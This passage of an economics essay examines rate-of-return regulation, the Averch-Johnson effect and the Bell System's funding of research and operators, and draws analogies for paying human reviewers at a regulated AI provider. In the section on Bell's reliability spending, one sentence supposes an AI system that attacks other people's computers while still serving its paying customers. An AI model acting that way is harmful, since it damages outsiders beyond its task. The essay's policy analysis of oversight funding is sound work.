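All of this depends on the allowed return being higher than the cost of capital. If investors in an AI company required 12% and the commission allowed 10%, the monitoring system would earn shareholders $10 million less than they required in its first year, and they would prefer that the company hire reviewers instead. A commission could easily set the return too low for an industry whose investors are used to rapid growth. The company would then also have reason to avoid other investment, including the computers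 its customers need.

### Entering other markets at a loss

Averch and Johnson also concluded from the model that a regulated company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even if it loses money there. It may drive out lower-cost competitors or discourage them from entering. They applied this conclusion to the telephone and telegraph industry.

Suppose a company with an allowed return of 10% and a cost of capital of 8% invests $1 billion in a second market. Its business there earns $70 million a year after wages, which is $10 million less than investors require. But the commission applies the limit to the company as a whole, so the larger rate base raises the profit it may earn by $100 million a year. If its original customers will bear higher prices, the company can collect the remaining $30 million from them. Shareholders then receive $20 million more than they require.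 A competitor without such customers might fail in the second market even if it could provide the service for less.

If the commission let an AI provider add testing laboratories to its rate base, the provider could use this advantage to sell safety tests to other companies below cost. Independent evaluators would struggle to match its prices. To prevent this, the commission would have to keep separate accounts for each business and refuse to let one pay for another.

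### Tests on power plants

Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, reported strong confirmation of the effect in American power stations. According to Czamanski and colleagues, Courville used data on 110 plants to estimate how output depended on the cost of the plant and the fuel it burned. To minimise its costs, a company should spend more on a plant only as long as this saves at least as much on fuel. Courville rejected the hypothesis that companies had followed this rule for 105 of the 110 plants, and concluded that they had spent too much on capital.

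Spann estimated λ, which would be zero if regulation had no effect, using one data set on 35 new plants and another on 24 large companies. The estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.68, and all differed from zero at the 1% significance level.

The third study, *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (Petersen, 1975), tested the prediction that the bias grows as the allowed return falls. It covered plants that had recently added a lot of capacity, observed from 1966 to 1968. Costs per unit were about 7% higher in states with a regulatory commission. Where the allowed return was closer to the cost of capital, costs were higher and a larger share of spending went to capital, as the model predicts.

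In *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, McKay (1978) reworked all three studies and found none convincing. McKay's main objection to Courville was that a plant's cost mostly reflects its size. A utility needs enough capacity to meet peak demand, so a large plant is no sign of waste. The utility really trades capital against fuel when it chooses how efficiently the plant turns heat into electricity. McKay found that differences in plants' cost per unit of capacity explained almost none of the differences in their efficiency.

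McKay disagreed with Spann, arguing that a ceiling on profit can bind without causing waste because taxes on property and company income make capital more expensive, which counters the incentive to use too much of it. After allowing for these taxes, McKay could not reject the hypothesis that the plants Spann studied used the right amount of capital.

Of the nine plants Petersen studied in states without a commission, seven were in Texas and burned only gas. In the regulated states, just 4 of 46 plants burned only gas. Gas plants were cheaper to build and run, so Petersen's comparison may have measured the effect of fuel rather than regulation. McKay considered whether regulation itself had led utilities to avoid gas, but found that utilities in Louisiana, which had both a commission and plenty of gas, also overwhelmingly chose it.

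McKay then ran a new test of whether the owners of 39 plants from the early and middle 1960s had paid too much for thermal efficiency, and found no sign that they had. If the cost of capital was 6%, about four fifths of the plants seemed to have too little capital. The test was weak, because McKay could not estimate precisely what extra efficiency cost. It also left out other ways of using too much capital, such as choosing an expensive site or retiring old plants too early.

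Two more studies that Czamanski and colleagues reviewed also failed to find the effect. Boyes used data on 60 plants and estimated λ at 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fox studied 28 companies and concluded that they behaved as if they maximised revenue instead of profit.

Even the favourable results would be weak evidence about reviewers, because these studies mainly measured whether utilities bought too much plant to save fuel. Courville dropped labour from the calculation after it gave implausible results, and Boyes noted that capital and fuel made up about 95% of input costs. With labour such a small share, a company could neglect its staff with little effect on the data. At an AI provider, reviewers could be a larger share of costs, and equipment could replace them more easily.

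### Whether commissions enforce the ceiling

Joskow objected in 1974 that the Averch-Johnson model misdescribes what commissions do. He argued that commissions care mainly about preventing price increases, which bring complaints, and do not watch a company's return from year to year (quoted in Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987, *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*). If a company's costs are falling, it can leave its prices alone and keep almost any profit it makes, so it has good reason to keep costs down. If its costs are rising, it has to keep asking for higher prices. The commission then examines its return repeatedly, and the model becomes more realistic.

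Israilevich and Kowalewski tested Joskow's account on the seven major electricity companies in Ohio from 1965 to 1982. The companies rarely asked for a hearing in the late 1960s, when electricity prices barely moved, but they asked much more often from 1976, as costs climbed. They produced less efficiently in the second half of the period, as Joskow had predicted. Regulation also slowed their adoption of better technology, but less so in the years of frequent hearings, which Joskow's account had not led the researchers to expect.

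Neither falling nor rising costs would do much for human oversight. If computing became cheaper and an AI provider's costs fell, it would seldom face a rate hearing and could keep the savings from dismissing reviewers. If its costs rose, frequent hearings would make those savings short-lived but increase its incentive to spend on equipment instead of staff. The commission would probably need both a balancing account to stop the provider from keeping the savings and a return on staff costs to offset the preference for equipment.

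### Evidence from four decades of rate cases

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, used much more data than the earlier researchers, covering about 3,600 rate cases of American electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022. They measured generosity as the gap between the allowed return on equity, which is the part meant for shareholders, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds. They then tested whether a utility's capital grew faster when this gap widened from one rate case to the next, after removing changes common to all utilities at the time.

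*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) reports that a utility holds 2–4% more capital for each additional percentage point of return on equity. The 2025 version gave the range as 3–4%. In the study's main estimate, which covers 1,298 cases, one additional point was associated with 3.4% more capital, and the commission approved a 2.6% larger rate base in the following case. For an AI provider with a rate base of $40 billion, the published range would mean $0.8–1.6 billion of additional plant for a one-point increase in return.

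Operating expenses showed no clear change. That fits the idea that utilities expand only what earns a return, but most of these expenses were the costs of generating electricity, so the result is weak evidence about staff. In local distribution networks, a return one percentage point higher was associated with 3.1% more capital and 4.7% higher operating costs. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that new equipment may add operating and maintenance costs. Similarly, an AI provider that built more monitoring systems might need more people to run them, even though it earned no return on their wages.

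Unlike the tests of the 1970s, the design covers whole companies instead of single plants. It also compares each utility with itself over time, so lasting differences such as access to cheap gas cannot explain the result. It cannot fully establish cause and effect, however. A commission that wanted more investment might have raised the allowed return to get it, or a state might have become friendlier to its utilities in several ways at once. Some of the additional capital may also have existed already and moved onto the utility's books from another owner.

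The result also fits poorly with the original model, in which a higher allowed return leads the company to use less capital. Petersen's finding went in the direction the model predicts, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the reverse, yet economists have counted both as evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect. The newer finding fits the arithmetic of a rate case better. If the commission sets prices to cover whatever investment it approves, shareholders gain (s − r) on each dollar, so the company tries harder to win approval when that margin is wide. The example of reviewers and equipment uses the same reasoning, and the surplus there would vanish if the commission lowered s to r. Lowering the allowed return might therefore help human oversight in practice, even though the textbook model suggests it would hurt it.

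The cost of overinvestment seems modest next to the excess return. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimate is that customers overpaid by $6.2 billion a year on the capital that utilities already had, and by $7.2 billion once the additional capital is included. So only about a seventh of the loss came from distorted investment, and the rest was a transfer from customers to shareholders. An AI provider's neglect of human review could be more serious than these sums suggest, because an accident might cost far more than any overspending on equipment.

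### Whether allowed returns exceed the cost of capital

The size of the bias depends on the gap between s and r, and nobody can observe r directly. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the cost of equity with the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula that many commissions also use:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is what investors can earn on safe government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return they expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. With a risk-free rate of 4%, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5%, the cost of equity is 7%. Raising β to 0.9 and the premium to 7% brings it to 10.3%. An allowed return of 10% would be three percentage points too high by the first calculation and slightly too low by the second, which gives utilities a reason to argue for the second.

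In their central case, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that allowed returns on equity have generally been 2 to 5 percentage points too high since the late 1990s. More conservative assumptions reduce the gap to between half a point and 2 points, but they also imply that allowed returns in the 1980s and 1990s were far below the cost of equity. That is hard to believe, because utilities kept raising money and building. British regulators allowed returns up to 4 points lower than American regulators did, and companies still found enough investors, which also supports the central case.

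Dunkle Werner and Jarvis draw on two other studies. In 2019, Rode and Fischbeck found that changes in utilities' debt or risk could not explain why allowed returns had stayed high while interest rates fell. They suggested that commissions were reluctant to go below 10%, a round number with no economic meaning. In a 2025 report for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, Ellis compared utilities' market value with the equity recorded in their accounts and found a similar gap. If a company earns 10% on $100 of equity and investors require only 7%, they will pay about $143 for the shares, assuming no growth. A price well above $100 therefore suggests that the allowed return is too high.

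The rate-setting procedure helps keep allowed returns above the cost of equity. Utilities can usually decide when to ask for a new rate case, and they wait longer when the current return suits them. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that each additional year between cases was associated with a gap about 0.14 percentage points wider. Allowed returns rose quickly when interest rates rose but came down slowly when rates fell. They recommend that commissions review returns on a fixed schedule and make their own estimate of the cost of equity before hearing the company's.

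A commission may have reason to leave a company some profit above its cost of capital. Czamanski and colleagues show with a model of managers' behaviour that removing all of this profit may do harm when the commission cannot detect waste, because managers then have nothing to gain from running the company well. The right amount depends on how well the commission can monitor the company. Outsiders find an AI provider's work hard to judge, so this argument would support allowing it a higher return, which would also strengthen its preference for equipment over staff.

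American utilities have probably earned more than their investors required, though the amount is uncertain. Roughly half of a utility's capital is debt, on which the allowed return is usually close to the actual cost, so an excess of 4 points on equity means about 2 points on the whole rate base, the gap used in the example of reviewers and equipment. If the true excess on equity were between half a point and 2 points, shareholders would earn a surplus of about $1 million to $5 million on the monitoring system in its first year, instead of $10 million, and still nothing on the reviewers.

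## How the Bell System paid for research, reliability and universal service

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network until its break-up in 1984. It supported Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose scientists won seven Nobel Prizes, although rate-of-return regulation gives a utility little reason to employ scientists, since their wages earn no return. The system's parent company, AT&T, owned most of the local telephone companies, the long-distance lines and Western Electric, which made the equipment. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of the laboratory. *Innovation's Golden Triangle* (2016), a history of how Bell financed its science, argues that the company built up its research by exploiting rate-base regulation.

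### How Bell became a regulated monopoly

Bell's first monopoly depended on patents. After they expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, many in places that Bell had ignored. By 1907 the independents had 3.0 million telephones to Bell's 3.1 million, according to Richard Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*. By then, Bell's average revenue per telephone had fallen to $43, from $88 in 1895.

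In 1907 a group of bankers that included J. P. Morgan's firm took control of AT&T and made Theodore Vail its president. According to *The Competitive Years*, a history of the period, the bankers had seen federal regulation end price wars among the railways while leaving managers in charge, and they wanted the same for telephones. Vail, who called his policy "One System, One Policy", bought up rivals and argued for state regulation. In 1906 he had relayed a former city official's advice that a company might get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing to regulation early than by resisting it.

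Vail preferred state commissions to city councils partly because New York and Chicago supplied 30% to 35% of Bell's earnings. A city that set its own prices could keep them close to the cost of serving the city, which would leave Bell less money for rural lines. A state commission could base prices on the average cost of serving cities and rural areas.

The argument for a single telephone company differed from the argument for a single water company. The economist Richard Ely wrote in 1900 that competing telephone systems separate people who want to talk to each other. Where two companies refused to connect their lines, a customer needed two telephones to reach everyone. One network is therefore worth more to its users, even if it costs no less to run, and it could cost more. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that the number of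 possible connections grows with the square of the number of customers, so operators' work became much harder in large cities. Ely's argument would give little support to an AI monopoly, because a person who uses Claude can still write to a neighbour who uses ChatGPT.

No single law gave Bell its protection. In 1910 Congress put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railways and took little interest in telephones, considering only four rate cases in 24 years. Between 1910 and 1920, 31 states set up commissions to regulate service within their borders, and the commissions generally favoured a single network under one company.

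After AT&T's purchases of rivals drew the Justice Department's attention, the company agreed in the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 to sell the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. It still bought about 423,000 telephone lines from 1914 to 1920 and sold about 233,000, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The Interstate Commerce Commission later gained authority over mergers and approved 271 of 274 acquisitions from 1921 to 1934. The Communications Act of 1934 moved interstate service to a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and left local prices to the states.

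By 1932 AT&T served nearly 80% of American telephones. It had accepted price control, but state commissions had set prices closer to Bell's than to the independents' lower ones. Few regulators knew enough about the network to judge its costs.

### Who paid for universal service

Telephones spread fastest while Bell had rivals. Their number grew by about 6% a year from 1885 to 1894, under the patent monopoly. In the years Gabel lists between 1895 and 1905, growth ranged from 18% to 48%. Vail denied that competition had lowered prices, pointing out that they had fallen just as far in towns where Bell had no competitor. The yearly charge for a business telephone dropped from $68.10 to $36.00 between 1894 and 1909 in those towns, and from $78.65 to $41.25 in towns with a competitor. Vail attributed the lower prices to Bell's own cost savings. Gabel replies that Bell had shown no comparable savings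 during its patent monopoly. Bell may also have cut prices in towns where it was alone to deter competitors from entering.

The number of telephones, including those of the remaining independents, kept growing under regulation, from 13.4 million in 1920 to 104 million in 1968. That was an increase from about one telephone for every eight people to one for every two. The number grew by 4.4% a year, far more slowly than in the competitive years, but a large network could hardly have kept growing by a quarter or more every year.

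Regulators helped poorer and more remote customers through cross-subsidies. Under statewide pricing, city customers subsidized rural ones. After the Second World War, regulators also shifted a growing share of the cost of local networks onto long-distance calls, which held down the monthly charge for a telephone. Both practices fit Posner's description of taxation by regulation.

Local telephone service had earlier helped pay for long-distance service. *Technological Change, Contracting and the First Divestiture of AT&T* (Gabel, 1989) describes how AT&T improved its long-distance service around 1890 by having local companies replace single wires with pairs. Serving a customer over a pair cost about 35% more a year, and few customers made long-distance calls. The local companies paid the whole capital cost, and in return AT&T gave them 15% of the price of each long-distance call, up to five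 cents.

Minority shareholders of Central Union, Bell's company in Indiana, Illinois and Ohio, sued over this and other sacrifices. In 1917 a judge ruled largely in their favour, finding that AT&T had used some of the money it lent Central Union for its own national fight against the independents. The two sides then settled, but customers who had paid for the wires had no such claim.

### The licence fee

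Local companies paid for Bell's research mainly through a licence fee to AT&T. The fee also covered engineering advice, legal work, help with finance and other central services. Commissions treated it as an operating expense and let the companies recover most of it through telephone prices.

For decades the fee was a fixed percentage of each local company's revenue. The fee, then 4.5%, was the disputed expense in the Missouri telephone case of 1923. The state commission had disallowed just over half of it, and the Supreme Court overruled the commission. In *Michigan Bell Telephone Co. v. Odell* (1930), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted that the services were worth at least what Michigan Bell paid for them, and noted that the payment had fallen substantially since the suit began. By the early 1970s the fee was down to 1%.

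With a percentage fee, a company doesn't have to justify each project, but the fee also separates what customers pay from what the company spends. If AT&T spent less than it collected, it could keep the difference. When California's regulator suggested that Pacific Telephone, the state's main Bell company, should pay only $1,850,000 a year, AT&T refused, saying that its costs already exceeded the fee it collected (California Public Utilities Commission, 1949).

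In October 1974 AT&T began charging its actual costs, plus a return on the capital it used to provide the services. The table gives Pacific's payments and its share of Bell Laboratories' research costs, as reported in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979).

| Year | Licence payment | Share of research costs | Research as a proportion of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
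| 1965 | $12.2 million | $6.5 million | 53% |
| 1970 | $19.1 million | $10.0 million | 53% |
| 1974 | $29.6 million | $16.8 million | 57% |
| 1975 | $46.7 million | $19.2 million | 41% |

Pacific's payment rose by 57% in 1975, the first full year of the new method, while its share of research costs rose by only 14%. Most of the additional money went to services other than research. The increase supports AT&T's claim that the percentage fee had not covered its costs, although it could also mean that AT&T charged for more services once it could recover their full cost.

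By 1977 Pacific was paying a fee of $69.4 million, or about 2% of its operating expenses. About 40% of the fee went to Bell Laboratories, so research made up less than 1% of the company's expenses, and few customers would have noticed it on their bills. In the example of the invented AI provider, human review adds 5%, which customers would be much more likely to notice.

### What the laboratory did with the money

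AT&T and Western Electric paid for the two main kinds of work at Bell Laboratories. AT&T paid for what it called research and fundamental development, and passed the cost to the local companies in the licence fee. Western Electric paid for the design of particular products, about 45% of the laboratory's work, and recovered the cost when it sold equipment. Local companies added that equipment to their rate bases, so telephone customers also paid for product design, plus a return on it.

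Bell Labs billed AT&T $218 million for research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976. One of its executives testified that about a quarter of this, roughly $55 million, went to basic research, which sought scientific understanding with no product in mind. Western Electric paid for nearly half of the laboratory's work, so basic research made up no more than about a seventh of its total spending.

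Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, told the California commission that much of this research would probably not happen if the local companies stopped paying. No single local company could afford it, he said, and an equipment maker would not pay for work so far from its products. Tanenbaum was defending the fee, but his argument is plausible. A manufacturer can rarely collect all the benefits of a discovery in physics, and a company that served most of the country's telephones could expect to collect more of those benefits.

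Regulation let AT&T recover the cost of research from its customers, and the company had a further motive because research helped it keep its monopoly. J. E. Otterson of AT&T wrote in a 1927 memorandum, which Gabel quotes, that a primary purpose of the company was to defend its position in telephones. Otterson thought the best defence was to keep up research in the "no man's land" between telephones and neighbouring industries, so that AT&T would "always have something to trade" for other companies' inventions. An AI provider would have less to gain from human oversight, since a team of reviewers produces nothing to trade with a rival. It might still pay for reviewers willingly if it could lose its franchise over a serious accident.

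Bell's work on reliability also served its own interests, because the company had to operate whatever it installed. Its engineers planned standby power for telephone exchanges, routes around overloaded lines, and ways to add new equipment without interrupting service. Early lasers for optical cables lasted 10,000 hours on average, enough for a trial but not for a national network. Bell's researchers developed a method for measuring how the material aged and found that a tiny defect grew into a line that destroyed the device. They traced the problem to chemical elements moving within the crystal and designed a structure that resisted it. The average life rose to a million hours, but they considered even this too short for widespread use and were aiming for ten million.

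A failed laser would have interrupted calls and required Bell's staff to replace it, but an AI system that attacks other people's computers may still serve its paying customers well. Bell's spending on reliability is therefore better evidence that a monopoly will pay to keep its service running than that it will pay to protect outsiders.

### What regulators made of the bills

Regulators had less control over Western Electric than over the local telephone companies. They could not set its prices, but they could refuse to let a telephone company pass excessive prices on to customers. In an Illinois rate case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1934, the lower court had found Western Electric's prices and profits reasonable, except for a 10.2% price increase in November 1930. The lower court cut 10% from the prices charged after that increase when it calculated what Illinois Bell's customers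 should pay.

The licence fee was harder to check because it covered so many projects. The California Public Utilities Commission said its 1979 inquiry was, as far as it knew, the first complete investigation of the licence contract, which had existed in similar form since 1918. Two accountants spent about two years on the inquiry, and the commission noted that it could not ordinarily spare them during a rate case.

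One of the accountants, Lloyd Humphrey, examined 85 research projects and concluded that 71% of the spending led to products that Western Electric would sell. Humphrey wanted Western Electric to pay for that part, because its competitors had to recover their research costs in the price of their equipment, while telephone customers covered Western Electric's. Pacific replied that most of the work improved the network, whoever made the equipment.

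Both sides were partly right. One project studied how to operate telephone exchanges. Another, described as systems engineering, mostly developed features and pricing models for switchboards that Western Electric sold to offices in competition with other manufacturers. Telephone customers paid about $7 million for it over two years through the licence fee. Pacific refused to produce six other project files, and the commission treated the refusal as a failure to prove that customers should pay for those projects.

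The commission decided to allow an expense only if its direct and primary benefit went to telephone customers. It could not sort most of the research this way, so it let customers pay for half of the basic and applied research and half of the systems engineering. Together with its rulings on other departments, this disallowed $16 million of the fee for the year. The commission had already been making rough deductions, so the new ruling reduced Pacific's revenue requirement by only $5.8 million. Pacific still had to pay AT&T in full, so the disallowed part fell on Pacific's shareholders, mainly AT&T itself, which held about 90% of the shares.

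AI oversight would have trouble passing the same test. A tool that reveals what a model is doing may help the provider both prevent accidents and build a better product, and a commission would have to guess how much it contributes to each, as California did. Spending on a reviewer who protects outsiders might fail the test altogether unless a statute named that purpose, because the primary benefit would not go to customers.

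### Inspectors who could stop a shipment

The licence fee also paid for a quality assurance group at Bell Laboratories, which worked on behalf of the local companies. The group set quality standards for Western Electric's products, checked the manufacturing process, tested finished equipment and examined installations. It could stop Western Electric from shipping products that fell short of the standards. It had two representatives in San Francisco who worked with Pacific.

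Humphrey recommended that Western Electric pay for the quality assurance group, as manufacturers usually pay for their own quality control. The commission refused, reasoning that the inspectors approved equipment for the buyer and that having the manufacturer fund them would defeat their purpose. Western Electric paid for its own separate quality control programme. The commission therefore let customers pay the full cost of quality assurance, although it halved the allowance for research.

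The inspectors could stop a product, and the company they inspected did not control their budget. AI oversight would need both features. But the inspectors worked for a laboratory that Western Electric half owned, and AT&T owned both the seller and most of the buyers. If an AI provider's reviewers were paid from a separate charge on customers but still answered to the provider's chief executive, their independence would have the same weakness.

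### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to limit its business to regulated communications and government work. It also had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones.

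Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether opening the patents led to more invention by others. They matched Bell's patents with other companies' similar patents and compared how many later inventions built on each group before and after the decree. The matched patents indicate what would have happened to Bell's without the decree. Inventions that built on Bell's patents showed a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

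The decree probably did so little for telephone technology because Bell's local companies still bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, leaving few customers for other companies that used the free patents. In other industries, newcomers could use Bell's discoveries and find customers. The method depends on the matched patents being a fair comparison, which is harder to ensure for Bell's most original inventions because few patents resembled them.

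The result suggests that society could have benefited more from Bell's research. Telephone customers had helped pay for inventions that other industries could not freely use until the government intervened. A commission that allowed an AI provider to charge customers for safety research could require the provider, from the start, to publish that research or license it for free.

Bell continued its research after losing royalties on its existing patents, and its laboratory was still obtaining 500 to 600 patents a year in the 1970s. Telephone charges and equipment sales could fund the work without large royalties. This is some evidence that a protected company can share its discoveries and still afford research.

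### Why the operators stayed so long

Telephone operators are the closest parallel to the people who would oversee an AI system, although their job was to run the network rather than to check a machine. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. They also monitored and timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who could not get through and dealt with emergencies. In 1920 they made up 65% of telephone workers whose occupation the census recorded.

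Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. Bell put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. The monopoly may have kept its operators for so long because customers covered their wages. If so, a protected AI provider might keep its reviewers for the same reason.

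Feigenbaum and Gross instead attribute the delay to the shortcomings of the early machines. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than skilled operators. By 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T recommended them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

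The rest of the business also had to change. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but a dial could not transmit the name. AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial so that customers could spell the beginning of the name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, find new ways to handle billing and emergencies, teach the public to dial, and get commissions to approve new prices.

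Feigenbaum and Gross use a mathematical model to show why these connections can hold up automation. A company carries out several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one shared task, such as call switching. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − ½α(s + t) − βm

Here s is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and t is defined the same way for the activity's own task. α is the saving from automating both. m is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of having them fit together.

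For example, let α be 0.3 and β be 0.2. If people do everything, each activity costs 0.80. If the company automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.85, because the machines don't fit the rest of the business. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50, but it then has to buy machinery for every task, which pays only if the company handles enough calls.

This helps explain why Bell took another sixty years after Norfolk to finish converting its network to dial service. Switching by hand became disproportionately difficult as a city grew, so machines saved the most in large cities and little in small towns. About 32% of the network had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Bell converted the rest as the equipment improved and towns grew. Feigenbaum and Gross think the Depression and the Second World War interrupted the work too briefly to explain the delay.

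They also doubt that monopoly was the cause. Rate-of-return regulation can weaken the incentive to cut costs, but automatic exchanges replaced labor with capital, as the Averch-Johnson model predicts. AT&T was large enough to spread the cost of development, and it made its own switches. Even if regulation fixed its profit margin, AT&T could earn more by serving more customers, which required relieving the bottleneck at the switchboard.

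The timing partly supports them. Bell held back from automatic switching when it had the most competition, and installed its first dial telephones six years after the Kingsbury Commitment. But some of its competitors moved sooner. By 1904 independent companies had automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two towns in Massachusetts, where AT&T's engineers could observe them. Richard Gabel writes that Bell's leaders resisted dial service. Vail objected in 1913 that the system was not automatic for the subscriber, who had to do all the work of connecting the call.

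Independents also installed automatic switches in small rural exchanges, where switchboards were hard to staff day and night. This casts some doubt on the claim that small towns had to wait because automatic switching was unprofitable there. The independents may have accepted poorer service than Bell would, or valued night-time calls more. But a competitor in a small town might also have pushed Bell to convert earlier.

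Technical and organisational obstacles probably account for most of the wait before 1919. Bell's reluctance may have added some years, at most about fifteen counting from the independents' exchanges of 1904. Monopoly could have had a larger effect after 1919, when few towns had a competing telephone company. Feigenbaum and Gross infer this effect from AT&T's incentives and do not measure it, so its size remains uncertain.

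Monopoly did not protect operators' jobs once automatic switching was ready. Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities of up to 100,000 people before and after their first switch to dial, with other cities as a control. The number of operators fell by nearly half. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and were older on average, which suggests that the remaining work needed more experience. A companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women who had been operators when their city converted were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later.

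Reviewers at a protected AI provider could expect much the same once software could do part of their job. Telephone operators lasted because billing, directories and customer service all depended on them. A regulator could create a similar dependence by requiring a reviewer's approval before the provider releases a model or gives an AI agent new powers. The provider could not then dismiss its reviewers without halting its business, though it could still press them to approve more quickly.

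## Why the funding depends on keeping rivals out

The Bell System could add the cost of research and rural service to its prices because few of its customers could choose another telephone company. From the late 1960s regulators and courts let rivals in, and by 1984 the system had broken up. An AI provider that charged its customers for human oversight would need similar protection from competition, unless its rivals had the same expense or its customers would pay more to stay.

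### How a rival drains the fund

In the earlier example, two companies each spend $10 a unit on supply. The first spends another $1 a unit on oversight, while its rival skips oversight and charges $10.50. Suppose the $10 includes a fair return to investors, and the first company sells 100 units a year at $11 and spends $100 a year on oversight however many it sells. If the rival takes 40% of those sales, the first company must collect the $100 from 60 units, or $1.67 from each, and its price rises to $11.67. The price gap grows from 50 cents to $1.17, so more customers leave.

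The losses stop if enough customers will pay extra to stay. Let M be the most that any customer would pay, and assume that customers' limits run evenly from zero to M. If a share s of them stays, the oversight charge is 1/s dollars and the price difference is 1/s − 0.5, so

s = 1 − (1/s − 0.5) / M

In the example, a price difference of 50 cents drove away 40% of customers, which makes M $1.25. At that value the equation has no solution. Once the price reaches $11.67, the provider sells only about 7 units. Each unit would then have to cover $15 of oversight, and the remaining customers would leave. If M were $5, the rival would take 10% of sales at first, and the provider's loss would settle at about 13% of sales, with a price of $11.15. The provider can keep its full oversight budget only if M is at least $2.91.

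A commission could hold the price down and accept less oversight. With M at $1.25, the provider would raise the most money by charging about $10.88. It would keep 70% of its customers and collect $61 of the $100. If the rival then cut its price to $10, the provider could raise at most about $31.

If the whole cost of oversight rose in proportion to use, as reviewers' wages do, the charge would stay at $1 a unit and the spiral would not start. But 40% of the use would still have moved to a company that checks nothing, and that use would still put outsiders at risk.

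A natural monopoly has some protection even without a franchise, because a smaller rival has higher costs. If the rival in the example spent $11.20 to supply a unit, it could not profitably undercut a price of $11. The provider can therefore add an oversight charge to its price, up to the size of its cost advantage. For a larger charge, it needs loyal customers or a law that keeps rivals out.

### How Bell's protection ended

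Bell's protection from rivals weakened first in equipment. AT&T's tariff, the published terms of its service, forbade customers to attach anything to the network that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter's company in Dallas made the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and connected the caller to someone on a two-way radio. Carter's company sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies warned customers that using one broke the tariff.

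AT&T argued that it had to control every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility and that the suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found no adequate evidence for either fear. It struck down AT&T's ban on outside equipment because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The commission relied on a 1956 case about a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece, in which a court upheld a customer's right to use the telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T could still bar devices that did damage and set technical standards for the rest.

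An AI provider that wanted rivals excluded for safety would be repeating AT&T's argument, and a regulator could again respond by setting a standard and admitting anyone who meets it. The provider would have a better case than AT&T if a rival's model endangered other people, but even then the ruling would support excluding only companies that skipped the oversight.

New technology opened the long-distance market to rivals. Microwave links carry calls by radio between towers, so a new company did not have to string wires across the country. By July 1970 the FCC (1970) had a large number of applications to build such links for specialised services, many of them from companies associated with Microwave Communications of America, or MCI. The Comptroller General's *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed*, a report to Congress, concluded that microwave, satellites and coaxial cable had broken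 down the industry's natural-monopoly features, and that market growth had weakened them further.

AT&T's long-distance prices helped pay for local networks, but a company that carried only long-distance calls had no local network to support. Unless regulators made it contribute, it could charge less than AT&T without being any more efficient.

MCI moved beyond specialised lines with Execunet, a service that competed with ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC ordered it to stop. In 1977 Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for a federal appeals court in *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. FCC*, found that the commission had not taken the steps the Communications Act required and could not simply assume that a monopoly served the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stood. AT&T could not rely on a statute to keep MCI out, because none had made it the only long-distance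 company.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, the department accused Bell of keeping rival long-distance companies from connecting to its local networks, refusing to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. They suggest that regulation may have given Bell a motive. Commissions limited what Bell could earn on local service, so it may have tried to earn more in neighbouring businesses with looser controls. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, was convinced that regulated companies have a reason to monopolise that unregulated ones lack.

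On 8 January 1982, AT&T settled. It gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies when the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. The regional companies had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories.

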